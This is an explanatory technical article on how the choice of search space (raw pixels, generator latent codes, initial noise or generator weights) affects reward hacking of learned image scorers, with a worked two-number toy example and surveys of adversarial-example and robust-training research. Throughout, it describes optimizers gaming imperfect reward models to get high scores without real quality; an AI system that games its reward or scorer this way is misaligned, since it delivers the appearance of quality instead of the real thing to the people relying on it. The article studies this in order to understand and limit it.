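# How the choice of search space affects the exploitation of learned scorers

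## Scorers, generators and the places to search

A learned scorer is a neural network that takes an image and returns a single number, such as an estimate of how beautiful the image is or how well it matches a caption. Its makers train it on examples, usually human ratings or choices. People use scorers to rank and filter images, and also as targets for an optimizer, a program that repeatedly changes an image to raise its score. The score only approximates what the scorer's makers care about, so an optimizer that raises it far enough may produce images on which the approximation fails.

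Optimizers differ in their search space, meaning what they are allowed to change. Some alter an image's pixels directly. Others alter the random numbers that a generator, a type of network, turns into pictures. Still others alter the generator's weights, the values set by training. Many researchers expect the choice to matter, because a generator that has learned from photographs tends to produce images that look like photographs. In *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) write that regularization is meant to keep a generator's outputs close to the image manifold, roughly the region of realistic images, "thus avoiding reward hacking". Reward hacking means getting a high score without the quality that the score should track. The question here is whether staying close to the image manifold does prevent reward hacking, an idea that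 contains more than one claim.

### Learned scorers

An image x with D pixel values is a list of D numbers, and a scorer r assigns it a score r(x). An ordinary image classifier outputs a value for every category, and the value for "dog" can serve as a score for how dog-like a picture is. CLIP, a pair of networks from 2021, maps images and texts to embeddings in a shared space, where the similarity between an image and a caption measures how well they match. Several popular scorers build on CLIP, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes the main ones. An aesthetic predictor uses an image's CLIP embedding to estimate how people would rate the image, ignoring the prompt. HPS v2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on records of which generated images people preferred.

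Preference scorers often rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between scores into the probability of winning a comparison:

P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer of this type, fitted to around 5 million votes on images from more than 100 text-to-image models. Its developers randomly varied the colours of the training images and added pixel noise to make the score less sensitive to such low-level changes. When they used the scorer as a target, they still added a separate penalty for reward hacking.

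According to *GARDO* (2025), such penalties are needed because a reward model (another name for a learned scorer) learns from a finite dataset, so it is an imperfect proxy for human preference, and a generator that optimizes against it often produces extreme saturation or visual noise. The votes constrain r on the sort of images that people voted on, but hardly at all on television static. Even among ordinary images, they only make the error r − q small on average, where q(x) is the true quality of an image x, so the error can still be very large on a rare few.

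### Climbing the score

Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, can also compute how much r would change if each pixel changed slightly. The list of these D sensitivities is the gradient, ∇r(x). Gradient ascent takes a small step along it and repeats:

x ← x + η∇r(x),

where η is the step size. For a small step the score rises by about η‖∇r(x)‖², so it rises wherever the gradient is not zero. The climb ends at a point where no small change helps, which may be a low peak with a far higher one elsewhere. The scorer's own weights stay fixed throughout, and q appears nowhere in the procedure.

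A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has nearly 200,000 values. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out that when gradient ascent can change all of them, it tends to make changes that are too small to notice but drastically alter the network's output. This produces an adversarial example instead of the meaningful edit the user wanted. To avoid this, they run the same ascent on the inputs of a generator.

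### Generators

A generator G maps a vector z of random numbers to an image G(z). In a GAN (generative adversarial network) or the decoder of a VAE (variational autoencoder), z is a latent code much shorter than the image. The standard StyleGAN models use codes of 512 numbers, and the VAE that Goldwasser and Hooker trained on handwritten digits uses 64 numbers for an image of 784 pixels.

Diffusion and flow models start instead from Gaussian noise, usually with as many numbers as the image, and transform it gradually. A flow model solves the differential equation dx/dt = v(x, t), where v is a trained network, from the noise x(0) = z to the image x(1). Latent diffusion models work in the compressed space of an autoencoder, so their noise has fewer numbers than the image. Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion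 Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, collect all the noise vectors, including the starting one, into z, because together they determine the output.

A generator's range is the set of all images it can produce from any z, however improbable the z and whatever the image looks like.

### The searches side by side

| What the optimizer changes | Goal | One step of gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels x | maximize r(x) | x ← x + η∇ₓr(x) |
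| Latent code z of a GAN or VAE | maximize r(G(z)) | z ← z + ηJᵀ∇ₓr(G(z)) |
| Initial noise z of a diffusion or flow model | maximize r(G(z)) | z ← z + ηJᵀ∇ₓr(G(z)) |
| Generator weights w | maximize the average of r(G_w(z)) over random z | w ← w + η × (average over z of Kᵀ∇ₓr(G_w(z))) |

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to z, K is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights, and the superscript T marks the transpose. All four steps start from the scorer's gradient with respect to the pixels and differ in what they multiply it by.

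Practical versions of these searches add limits. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) ran a pixel search and a latent search against the same classifiers. They let each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, or each entry of the latent code change by at most 0.3. Searches over initial noise often include a penalty that keeps z in the typical set of the Gaussian, the region where nearly all of its samples fall.

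Searches over pixels, codes and noise each deliver one image and start afresh for the next. Weight tuning delivers an altered generator, and the alteration affects everything that it produces afterwards. A noise policy lies in between: a second network learns to choose z, while the generator's weights stay as they were. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) sets out the target of such a policy, a reweighted noise distribution

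q*(z) ∝ N(z; 0, I) · exp(r(G(z))/α),

where α sets how strongly the score counts. If one draws noise from q* and passes it through G, the images follow p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/α), with p the generator's original distribution. That is also the ideal end point of weight tuning with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. So under perfect optimization the two methods would produce the same images, false peaks included, and the choice between them could not affect exploitation at all.

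The choice between penalizing a generator's outputs and penalizing its input noise matters because real optimization is far from perfect. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain that the KL penalty on the altered network's outputs is infeasible to compute for distilled generators, which compress many sampling steps into a few, and that a poor estimate of it can allow reward hacking. The corresponding penalty on the noise z is easy to compute, since it is roughly half the squared length of the change in z if the policy changes z only gently.

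### What passes through the generator

Suppose z has k entries. The Jacobian J then has D rows and k columns, and each column records how all the pixels respond to one entry of z. By the chain rule,

∇_z r(G(z)) = Jᵀ∇ₓr(x), with x = G(z).

If z takes a step η along this gradient, the image moves, to first order, by

Δx ≈ ηJJᵀ∇ₓr(x).

In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) use these formulas to explain attacks that reconstruct private training faces from a classifier. The columns of J span the tangent space, meaning the directions in which the image can move when z changes slightly. The scorer's gradient is the sum of a part inside the tangent space and a part at right angles to it, called the normal part. Each entry of Jᵀ∇ₓr is the inner product of the gradient with one column of J. The normal part has zero inner product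 with every column, so it contributes nothing to the step, however large it is.

In practice, most of the gradient is normal to the manifold. Peng and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between a network's gradient and the tangent space, which they estimated with the VAE decoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. For two face-recognition networks with ordinary training, the cosines were about 0.15 and 0.18, barely above the value for random vectors. This means that only 2 or 3 per cent of the gradient's squared length (the cosine squared) lies along the estimated manifold, and a pixel search follows the rest as well.

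This filter is real but limited. JJᵀ is a true projection only if the columns of J are orthonormal; otherwise it also stretches the step in the directions to which the image responds most. For a flow model there may be no normal part to remove. Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024) observe in *D-Flow* that, under mild assumptions, the map from noise to image is invertible, in which case J is square and removes no direction entirely. For an ideally trained model, they derive a step that favours directions in which the data vary a lot over directions in which they vary little. In every case the Jacobian filters the scorer's gradient and leaves its scores unchanged, so a false peak inside the generator's range is as high for a latent search as for a pixel search.

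### The data manifold, and three claims about it

In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest form of the hypothesis, which is that data with D coordinates often lie on an unknown smooth surface of dimension lower than D, called the data manifold. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, study a case where the manifold's coordinates are known. The dSprites dataset consists of 64-by-64 pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart, so each picture is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. But a heart's size, orientation and two position coordinates determine its picture, so the hearts form a four-dimensional surface.

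Nobody can write down such coordinates for photographs, so the evidence that photographs lie near a low-dimensional surface is indirect. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report that estimates of the intrinsic dimension of image datasets are orders of magnitude below the number of pixels, and that the dimension may vary from place to place. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) treats low dimension as an empirical premise and notes that real images concentrate near such a surface, not exactly on it. Whether an image counts as "off the manifold" therefore depends on a chosen distance threshold.

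With that caveat, an input that the scorer rates too highly is an off-manifold exploit if it is unlike real data and an on-manifold exploit if it is realistic. The claim that staying near the manifold limits exploitation can then be divided into three claims, which need separate names because the evidence for each is so different.

A search over a generator's latent codes can leave the data manifold if the generator can produce images off it. Peng and colleagues describe a search over GAN codes as effectively restricted to the manifold of the GAN's training data. However, according to *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024), standard decoders do not preserve the topology of the data, so a path through latent space is not guaranteed to stay among realistic images. With an invertible flow, the search can reach any image, even static, because every image is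 G(z) for some z.

Proximity is the weaker claim that a latent search leaves the manifold less often, or less far, than a pixel search does. The derivation by Ben-Hamu and colleagues supports this claim, which concerns where an optimizer tends to go, not where it can go. Only measurement can show whether it holds for a given generator and amount of optimization. Tang and colleagues found that noise search without a safeguard occasionally produced high-scoring samples outside the support of the pretrained model.

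Harmlessness is the claim that whatever a search finds on the manifold is acceptable. People argue for this claim least, yet the "thus" in the sentence from Luo and colleagues depends on it. Staying near real images rules out off-manifold exploits by definition, but it does not rule out exploits on the manifold. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) optimized the initial noise of image generators against common scorers, using prompts that did not mention race. When the target was HPS or ImageReward, another preference scorer, a classifier labelled more than 80 per cent of the images that had begun with Black subjects as showing White subjects after optimization. A portrait of a White doctor is no less realistic than one of a Black doctor, so no measure of distance from the manifold would detect the change.

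### An image made of two numbers

A toy case shows how the searches and the claims fit together. Let an image consist of two numbers, t and u. Real images all have u = 0, and their t follows N(0, 1), the standard normal distribution, so the data manifold is the line u = 0. Let the true quality be

q(t, u) = −(t − 1)² − u²,

which is highest, at 0, for the image (1, 0). The scorer is

r(t, u) = −(t − 1)² + 5u + 12·exp(−(t − 4)²/0.02).

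The scorer has two errors. The term 5u rewards departure from the line, which the true quality penalizes. Checking on real images could not reveal this error, because they all have u = 0. The second error is the last term, a narrow spike of height 12 at t = 4, where real images are possible but rare.

A pixel search starts at (0, 0) with η = 0.1. The slope of r in the u direction is 5 everywhere, so u grows by 0.5 at every step without limit. After 100 steps, t has settled at 1 and u has reached 50. The score is 5 × 50 = 250, and the true quality is −50² = −2,500. The score keeps rising while independently measured quality falls, a pattern researchers call reward over-optimization.

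Now let the generator be G(z) = (z, 0), whose range is exactly the manifold. Its Jacobian is the column (1, 0)ᵀ. At the starting point z = 0 the scorer's gradient is (2, 5), and Jᵀ∇r = 1·2 + 0·5 = 2, so the gradient's second component has no effect. With the same step size, gradient ascent in the latent space moves z to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488, and converges on the true optimum at z = 1, where the score and the true quality are both 0. The spike does not interfere, since it contributes only 3,600·exp(−450) to the slope at z = 1, which is effectively zero.

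An exhaustive search of the same latent space finds the spike. At t = 4 the scorer gives −9 + 12 = 3, which is higher than 0. (The exact peak is at t ≈ 3.995, with a score of about 3.01 and a true quality of about −8.97.) The winning image lies on the manifold, so containment holds perfectly, but harmlessness fails. Both runs use the same search space and scorer. The gradient search avoided the spike because of where it started. Ascent with small enough steps ends on the spike from any z above about 3.71, but a standard normal draw lands there only about once in 10,000 tries.

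Under random sampling, the risk of selecting an exploit grows with the number of draws. The scorer exceeds the honest best of 0 only for t between about 3.917 and 4.070, and about 2.1 in 100,000 draws from the normal distribution fall in that interval. Someone who draws 1,000 images and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 2 per cent chance of selecting an exploit. With 100,000 draws, the chance is 88 per cent.

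A search confined to the range of a slightly faulty generator can leave the manifold of real images but stay close to it. Suppose G(z) = (z, 0.1z), whose range is a line tilted slightly away from the real images. Ignoring the spike, the slope of the score along z is now −2(z − 1) + 0.5. Ascent from 0 stops at z = 1.25, where u = 0.125, whereas the pixel search had no stopping point. The search ends slightly off the manifold, and the true quality there is still about −0.08.

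For weight tuning, the generator has two weights, a and b, with G_w(z) = (z + a, b). Tuning starts from a = b = 0, where the generator's outputs match the real images. Averaged over z, the score is −1 − (a − 1)² + 5b plus a small contribution from the spike. The slope with respect to b is 5, as it was for the pixel u, and every sample moves off the line by the same amount. After 100 steps of size 0.1, the average score is about 249 and the average quality about −2,501, although each z is still an ordinary draw from N(0, 1). Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that if the weight gradient moves an output on a smooth manifold in a direction with any component at right angles to the manifold, every sufficiently small step along that gradient takes the output off the manifold. In the toy case, that component is the slope of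 5 with respect to b.

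## Searching over raw pixels

In the toy case, the pixel search moved without limit in a direction in which real images never vary, because the scorer had a steady slope there. Searches against real scorers fail in a similar way. Gradient ascent on the pixels of a photograph, or of a plain grey image, usually produces a fine, noise-like pattern that gets a very high score but in which people see nothing new. This happens partly because there are so many pixels, and partly because training leaves the scorer's behaviour in most directions largely to chance.

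### How tiny changes add up

A scorer need not be complicated for this to happen. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a linear one is enough. Let r(x) = w·x, where w holds one weight for each of the D pixel values, and let the optimizer change each pixel by at most ε. Its best move is to raise every pixel with a positive weight by ε and to lower every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

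ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_D|) = εaD,

where a is the average magnitude of a weight. No pixel ever changes by more than ε, but the rise in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has D = 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight has magnitude 0.01 and that each value changes by ε = 0.007, the smallest step of an 8-bit image in the units of GoogLeNet, a classifier from 2014. The aligned change raises the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5. If the sign of each value's change is instead chosen independently at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.027. The aligned change has nearly 400 times the effect, which is why a classifier can tolerate camera noise and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size.

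Goodfellow and colleagues tried the aligned step on a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, a case where the linear argument is exact. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent, although the added pattern did not look like either digit to a person. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers keep them close to linear because that makes them easier to train. A single step with ε = 0.007 changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph.

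The argument explains why the changes can be small. It also implies that a weight pattern whose sign flips from pixel to pixel adds up just as well as a smooth one, but this only partly explains why the changes look like noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) points to the architecture as a further cause. Many networks shrink the image between layers by skipping positions or pooling neighbours, and backpropagation through these layers leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The paper adds that nobody fully understands the effect. Tuning the step size did not remove the noise, although after many steps some of what the network really detects also appeared underneath it.

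### Directions that training leaves alone

The linear argument depends on the assumption that the scorer has sizeable weights in directions that carry no meaning. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that training does not remove these weights in a simple setting.

Their network has m neurons and computes

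N(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

where the cᵢ are fixed and gradient descent adjusts the weight vectors wᵢ. All training images lie in a flat subspace, and ℓ of the D directions in pixel space are at right angles to it. The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is always a combination of training images, so every update lies inside the subspace. The part of wᵢ at right angles to it therefore keeps the random value that it had before training began. At an input x for which k neurons are active, these leftovers give the network's gradient a part normal to the data whose length is at least

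√(kℓ / (2mD)),

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). For images of 784 pixels that fill only 32 dimensions, and with half the neurons active, the bound is about 0.49. Melamed and colleagues also prove that, if the unused directions far outnumber the neurons, a single direction at right angles to the data can flip the label of any image in the subspace. The term 5u in the toy scorer plays the part of such a leftover weight.

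Real images do not lie exactly in a subspace, so training has some effect in the remaining directions, but the effect is weak. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, 98 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance and 216 for 95 per cent. The proof covers only two-layer networks and data that lie in a flat subspace, though experiments with deeper networks agreed with it.

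It also suggests remedies, such as starting from smaller random weights or adding a penalty that shrinks all weights a little at each training step. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Off-manifold changes, which leave the data subspace, then had to be larger to flip a label, but on-manifold changes flipped labels almost as easily as before.

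Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect a model's sensitivity to off-manifold noise with the direction a pixel search takes. Adding very small random noise δ to an image changes the output r by about ∇r·δ, so the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. For noise at right angles to the manifold of real images, only the part of the gradient normal to the manifold counts. So the share of the sensitivity that comes from off-manifold noise equals the share of the gradient's squared length that is normal to the manifold. In the face-recognition networks that Peng and colleagues measured, this share was nearly 100%. At least for small steps, then, a scorer that overreacts to meaningless noise is one whose gradient points away from real images, and gradient ascent follows that gradient.

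### An early test of search spaces

A search space that favours regular images ought to help if meaningless noise were the only problem. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) effectively tested this idea in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring images and alters them at random, so it needs no gradient. The scorer was AlexNet, a classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and they tried to maximize its confidence in each category.

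One version of the algorithm changed the pixels of a 256-by-256 image independently. The other changed a small network that generates a pattern by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. These networks combine functions like sines and Gaussians, so their images tend to have symmetry and repetition instead of static. The independent pixels reached a median confidence of 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations. The pattern networks reached 88.11 per cent after only 5,000, with images people could not recognize.

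The more structured search space therefore yielded more exploits, but pixel space did not necessarily contain fewer. When Nguyen and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the pixels, they reached 99.99 per cent confidence with mostly unrecognizable images. Randomly mutating 200,000 separate numbers was a poor way to find such images, and the same optimizer was more effective with the pattern networks. How much a search space limits exploitation depends on the optimizer used.

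The pattern networks could also draw recognizable pictures. On a website called PicBreeder, people had bred such pictures with the same kind of network by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label was often related to the name the breeder had given. The search for high confidence mostly produced unrecognizable images instead. Unlike static, these images had features that set a category apart from others, but not the object those features belong to. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white ground, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence a little, which suggests that AlexNet was adding up local evidence and making little use of the overall shape.

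Nguyen and colleagues retrained classifiers with the fooling images as a separate category, with mixed results. After 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still found new images that a handwritten-digit classifier labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence. For an ImageNet classifier, retraining reduced median confidence in the evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures into the new category, so it had learned to detect the style of the pattern networks more than the absence of a real object.

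### The same images in other coordinates

The pattern networks narrowed the set of images that the search could easily reach. A gentler option leaves every image reachable and changes only the numbers in which the optimizer describes it. Write x = Aθ, where A is an invertible matrix, and run gradient ascent on θ. By the same chain rule as for a generator, the image moves by

Δx = ηAAᵀ∇r(x).

Because A is invertible, no direction disappears and every peak of the score stays exactly as high as it was. Only the speeds change.

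In the toy case, suppose the optimizer adjusts t and a new variable v, with u = 0.01v. With η = 0.1, each step now raises u by 0.1 × 0.01² × 5 = 0.00005. After 100 steps, t has settled at 1, u is only 0.005, and the true quality is −0.000025, which is nearly perfect. After a million steps, u is 50 and the true quality is −2,500, as in the original pixel search. The change of coordinates only slows the growth of u, so the result is good if someone stops the search early.

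For images, the natural choice is to describe a picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies, its Fourier components. In natural images, the power of a component with frequency f falls roughly as 1/f². Olah and colleagues rescale the components so that all of them have equal energy. Under plain gradient ascent, a component's speed is then proportional to 1/f², so a pattern that repeats 100 times across the image grows 10,000 times more slowly than one that repeats once. They found that the resulting images looked much better and took shape faster. They could not tell whether the new coordinates only sped up the search or also led it to different maxima, because their searches were still improving when they ended.

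*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains how the choice of coordinates can determine which peak a search reaches. A peak's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the search ends there, and changing coordinates can enlarge one basin while shrinking another. The article gives the example of two numbers that start at random and move downhill on (z² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1. If they move independently, they end at different minima half the time. Including a shared adjustable term in both makes them agree more often, although the function is unchanged. The article also runs gradient ascent through pattern-generating networks like those of Nguyen and colleagues, producing images that resemble paintings made with coloured light. This search space excludes many images, but its limits come from a formula rather than from photographs.

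### Shifting the image before scoring

Another common trick is to shift, crop or rotate the image slightly at random before each scoring. This also leaves every image reachable, but the search now maximizes the average score over these altered versions instead of the score of the original image.

For a linear scorer, averaging w·x over shifted copies of x is the same, apart from the edges, as averaging shifted copies of w and applying the result to x. If w is a checkerboard of +1 and −1, a shift by one pixel reverses every sign, so the average of the original and shifted versions is zero. Averaging barely changes smooth weight patterns. It therefore lowers false peaks that depend on the exact alignment of pixels, which a change of coordinates cannot do, and a longer search does not restore them.

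Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, combine both tricks to generate pictures from CLIP without a generator. They write the image as

x = ½ + ½ tanh(P₁ + … + P₂₂₄),

where each P is a layer at its own resolution, from 1×1 up to 224×224, which they enlarge to full size before adding. The search adjusts all layers at once. Since the finest layer can hold any pattern, the sum excludes nothing. But the 1×1 layer has one value per colour that changes all 50,176 pixels together, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. Leaving the tanh aside, that layer alone brightens the whole picture 50,176 times as fast as the finest layer does. In a fine checkerboard the contributions to such sums cancel, so the coarse layers hardly react to it.

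Fort and Whitaker ran 100 steps of ascent against three CLIP models together, using 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image at each step. Optimizing raw pixels alone gave the usual adversarial pattern. Adding the shifts, noise and three models produced some structure but no coherent picture. Building the image from layers at different resolutions then produced recognizable volcanoes and city streets. Fort and Whitaker report that neither the layers nor the random copies are enough alone. The finished images also have the 1/f² spectrum of natural images. The evidence is mostly example images, and quality varied between runs and prompts. Some CLIP models worked badly, and Fort and Whitaker could not find out why.

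### Exploits that are not noise

Once the noise is suppressed, the search exploits other errors in the scorer. Fort and Whitaker found that optimizing CLIP's score tends to produce pictures with the prompt's content written out in words. CLIP gives a picture containing the word "volcano" a high score for the caption "volcano", and shifts and coarse layers don't suppress legible writing. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" from the score. A similar negative term, for "multiple exposure", kept the search from stacking several images on top of each other. Both terms address specific exploits that had already been noticed.

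Smooth changes can also be almost invisible. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, started from AI-generated paintings and searched for pixel changes that would move their CLIP embeddings along the direction in which the embeddings of a large collection of paintings vary most. A limit kept each pixel within 0.05 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels discouraged noise. The paintings looked nearly the same afterwards. The embeddings of the four paintings with published figures, which have length 1, had moved by 0.21 to 0.47 in the plane of the two main directions of variation.

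A scorer that works from CLIP embeddings, as aesthetic predictors do, would therefore receive a substantially different input for what a person would call the same painting. Asperti tested only a small set of images and measured embeddings rather than preference scores, so it is unknown how much a score would change. Still, the finding is evidence against equating pixel exploits with high-frequency noise. It also casts doubt on the idea that such exploits must give the scorer abnormal inputs, because the embeddings moved along a direction in which those of ordinary paintings also vary.

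### Repairing the scorer instead

Adversarial training changes the scorer's weights to reduce its errors, whereas the methods above leave the weights fixed and try to avoid those errors. At each training step, a search finds the small change to the image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to give the right answer for the changed image. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to reduce one digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86 per cent or more, as one would expect if the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

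Adversarially trained networks have interpretable pixel gradients, which trace the object's outline or texture instead of looking like static. Srinivas and colleagues' explanation starts from a simpler form of robust training, which penalizes the squared length of the gradient. This penalty is the sum of a part along the data manifold and a part normal to it. Shrinking the part along the manifold reduces accuracy, because a classifier has to respond to the differences between a cat and a dog. Since shrinking the normal part doesn't reduce accuracy, a moderate penalty mostly removes that part.

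Srinivas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 support this for adversarial training as well. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to noise off the estimated manifold than to noise along it. As robust training increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same, and the gradients became more like those of a diffusion model trained on the images. Past a certain point, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and so did accuracy. The researchers have not rigorously proved that robust training must work this way.

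Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images by pixel ascent on a robust classifier's score, without special coordinates or penalties. For each ImageNet category, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images, drew a blurry starting image from it, and raised the classifier's score for that category while staying within a fixed distance of the start. The results were recognizable animals and objects. However, one robust classifier for horses and zebras still relied on a false cue, the background, so raising its score did not meaningfully translate one animal into the other.

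Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, did the same for CLIP. They fine-tuned its image network to withstand changes averaging about 1/255 per pixel value, and tested the result in CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts the curves of a drawing to match a caption. They then used another CLIP model to match each drawing to one of 100 candidate captions. Without random crops and similar transformations, the match was correct for 1 per cent of the drawings made with ordinary CLIP and 32 per cent of those made with the robust version. With the transformations, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. By this measure, the transformations helped more than the robust training, which added little once they were in use.

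### Whether a generator is needed

With suitable coordinates, random shifts or a robust scorer, pixel search produces pictures of what the caption describes. These results refute one simple reason for using a generator, that pixel search can only produce noise. The usual measures conflict on whether the pictures are realistic.

On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues reached an Inception Score of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading generator. The score is higher when a separate classifier is confident about each image and finds many categories among them. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Their explanation is that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer between classifiers, so the classifier behind the Inception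 Score is likely to be overconfident about them too.

Ganz and Elad found a similar split. They compared pixel search with a search over the latent code of VQGAN, an image generator, and used a separate CLIP model to score how well the images matched their captions. Pixel search with robust CLIP scored 36.8, while latent search scored 34.3 with robust CLIP and 33.4 with ordinary CLIP. On a larger set of captions, however, the pixel images had a much worse FID than those from GLIDE, a diffusion model of that period (42.3 against 12.2). Ganz and Elad suspect that the images' colourful, artistic style is the reason. Because the separate scorer was also a CLIP model, the higher match score may also reflect errors it shares with the CLIP model used in the search.

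Even these searches made some use of a model of real images. Santurkar and colleagues drew their starting points from Gaussians fitted to photographs, and Ganz and Elad drew theirs from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to small images, a very crude generator. Ganz and Elad also kept the random transformations in their pixel search. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) interprets the need for them as a sign that the robust gradients alone carry too little information to produce realistic images, and describes the results as often unrealistic. A scorer can learn to tell volcanoes from other things well without learning everything that makes a photograph of one realistic. A trained generator supplies some of that missing knowledge, which is the best argument for searching its latent codes instead of pixels.

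## Searching a latent code, and how the search leaves realistic images

Training corrects a generator's output only for the codes used during training, so the generator does not reliably produce realistic images from other codes. An optimizer can easily reach those codes. Some generators also have ordinary-looking codes that produce images unlike anything in the training data.

### The search step by step

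With a GAN, the search begins with a random code z, whose entries are usually independent draws from N(0, 1). The generator turns z into an image, the scorer rates it, and backpropagation through both networks shows how to change z for the next step. A search often takes several hundred steps.

Some GANs have more than one space to search. StyleGAN passes z through a mapping network M to get a second code, w = M(z), and generates the image from w, so an optimizer can change either z or w. BigGAN takes both z and a class embedding, which is a vector that represents one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

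A VAE has an encoder as well as a decoder, so a search can start from the code of a real example. *Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules* (2016), which introduced latent search for molecules, used a VAE because an ordinary autoencoder may have large "dead areas" whose codes decode to nothing valid. VAE training adds noise to each code, so the decoder must handle a wider variety of codes. It also includes a penalty that encourages every region to decode to something valid. The decoder still learns only from the noisy codes of its training examples, so gaps can remain.

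### What a short code rules out

Suppose a generator turns a code of 512 numbers into a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 196,608 values. Small changes to the code can move the image in at most 512 independent directions. On average, only 0.26 per cent of a random noise pattern's squared length lies in those directions, so the generator can produce almost no static.

A scorer's gradient is not quite a random pattern. For a small image change of fixed length along the manifold, the largest gain in score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the manifold. With the cosines that Peng and colleagues measured for face-recognition networks, a search confined to the manifold would have to change the image about six times as much as a pixel search for the same gain. This makes exploits larger, and so easier to notice, but does not remove them. The estimate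 holds only for small steps, and a search of several hundred steps can end far from its starting point.

### Codes outside the training distribution

During StyleGAN's training, every latent code w comes from the mapping network, and these codes fill only part of the space W. An optimizer that changes w directly can leave that part. In *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images* (2023), Harada, Aihara and Sakai moved 1,000 random codes in random directions for 500 steps each. With a StyleGAN2 trained on landscapes, moving the codes in a straight line ruined the images' realism.

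They also searched the landscape generator for images that an aesthetic predictor would score at 8.51, the highest score it gave any training landscape. Over 500 steps of ordinary gradient descent, the images gradually stopped looking real. The predictor was not solely responsible, because a second term in the objective pushed the latent code w to a set distance from its starting point. A search against CLIP for "a photo of a black cat" also lost realism, although its generator was trained on photographs of cats and could easily produce such an image.

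StyleGAN feeds the code w into many layers, and in training the layers of one image share a single code or at most two. The enlarged code space W+ gives every layer its own code. With 18 layers and 512 numbers per code, a point in W+ has 9,216 numbers, and training produced almost none of the possible combinations. People use W+ because this looser restriction lets it reproduce a given photograph more closely.

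Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, searched the full 9,216-number latent code of a StyleGAN2 face generator for pictures resembling Tom Cruise. To get a varied collection, they divided the combinations of age and hair length into cells and looked for a good image for each. They penalized the squared size of the code to keep it within the training distribution, but two versions of MAP-Elites, an algorithm that changes codes at random, still drifted outside it. Dividing total score by the number of filled cells gives averages of roughly −20,900 and −2,700 for these two versions, compared with about 62 for the better of two algorithms that used gradients.

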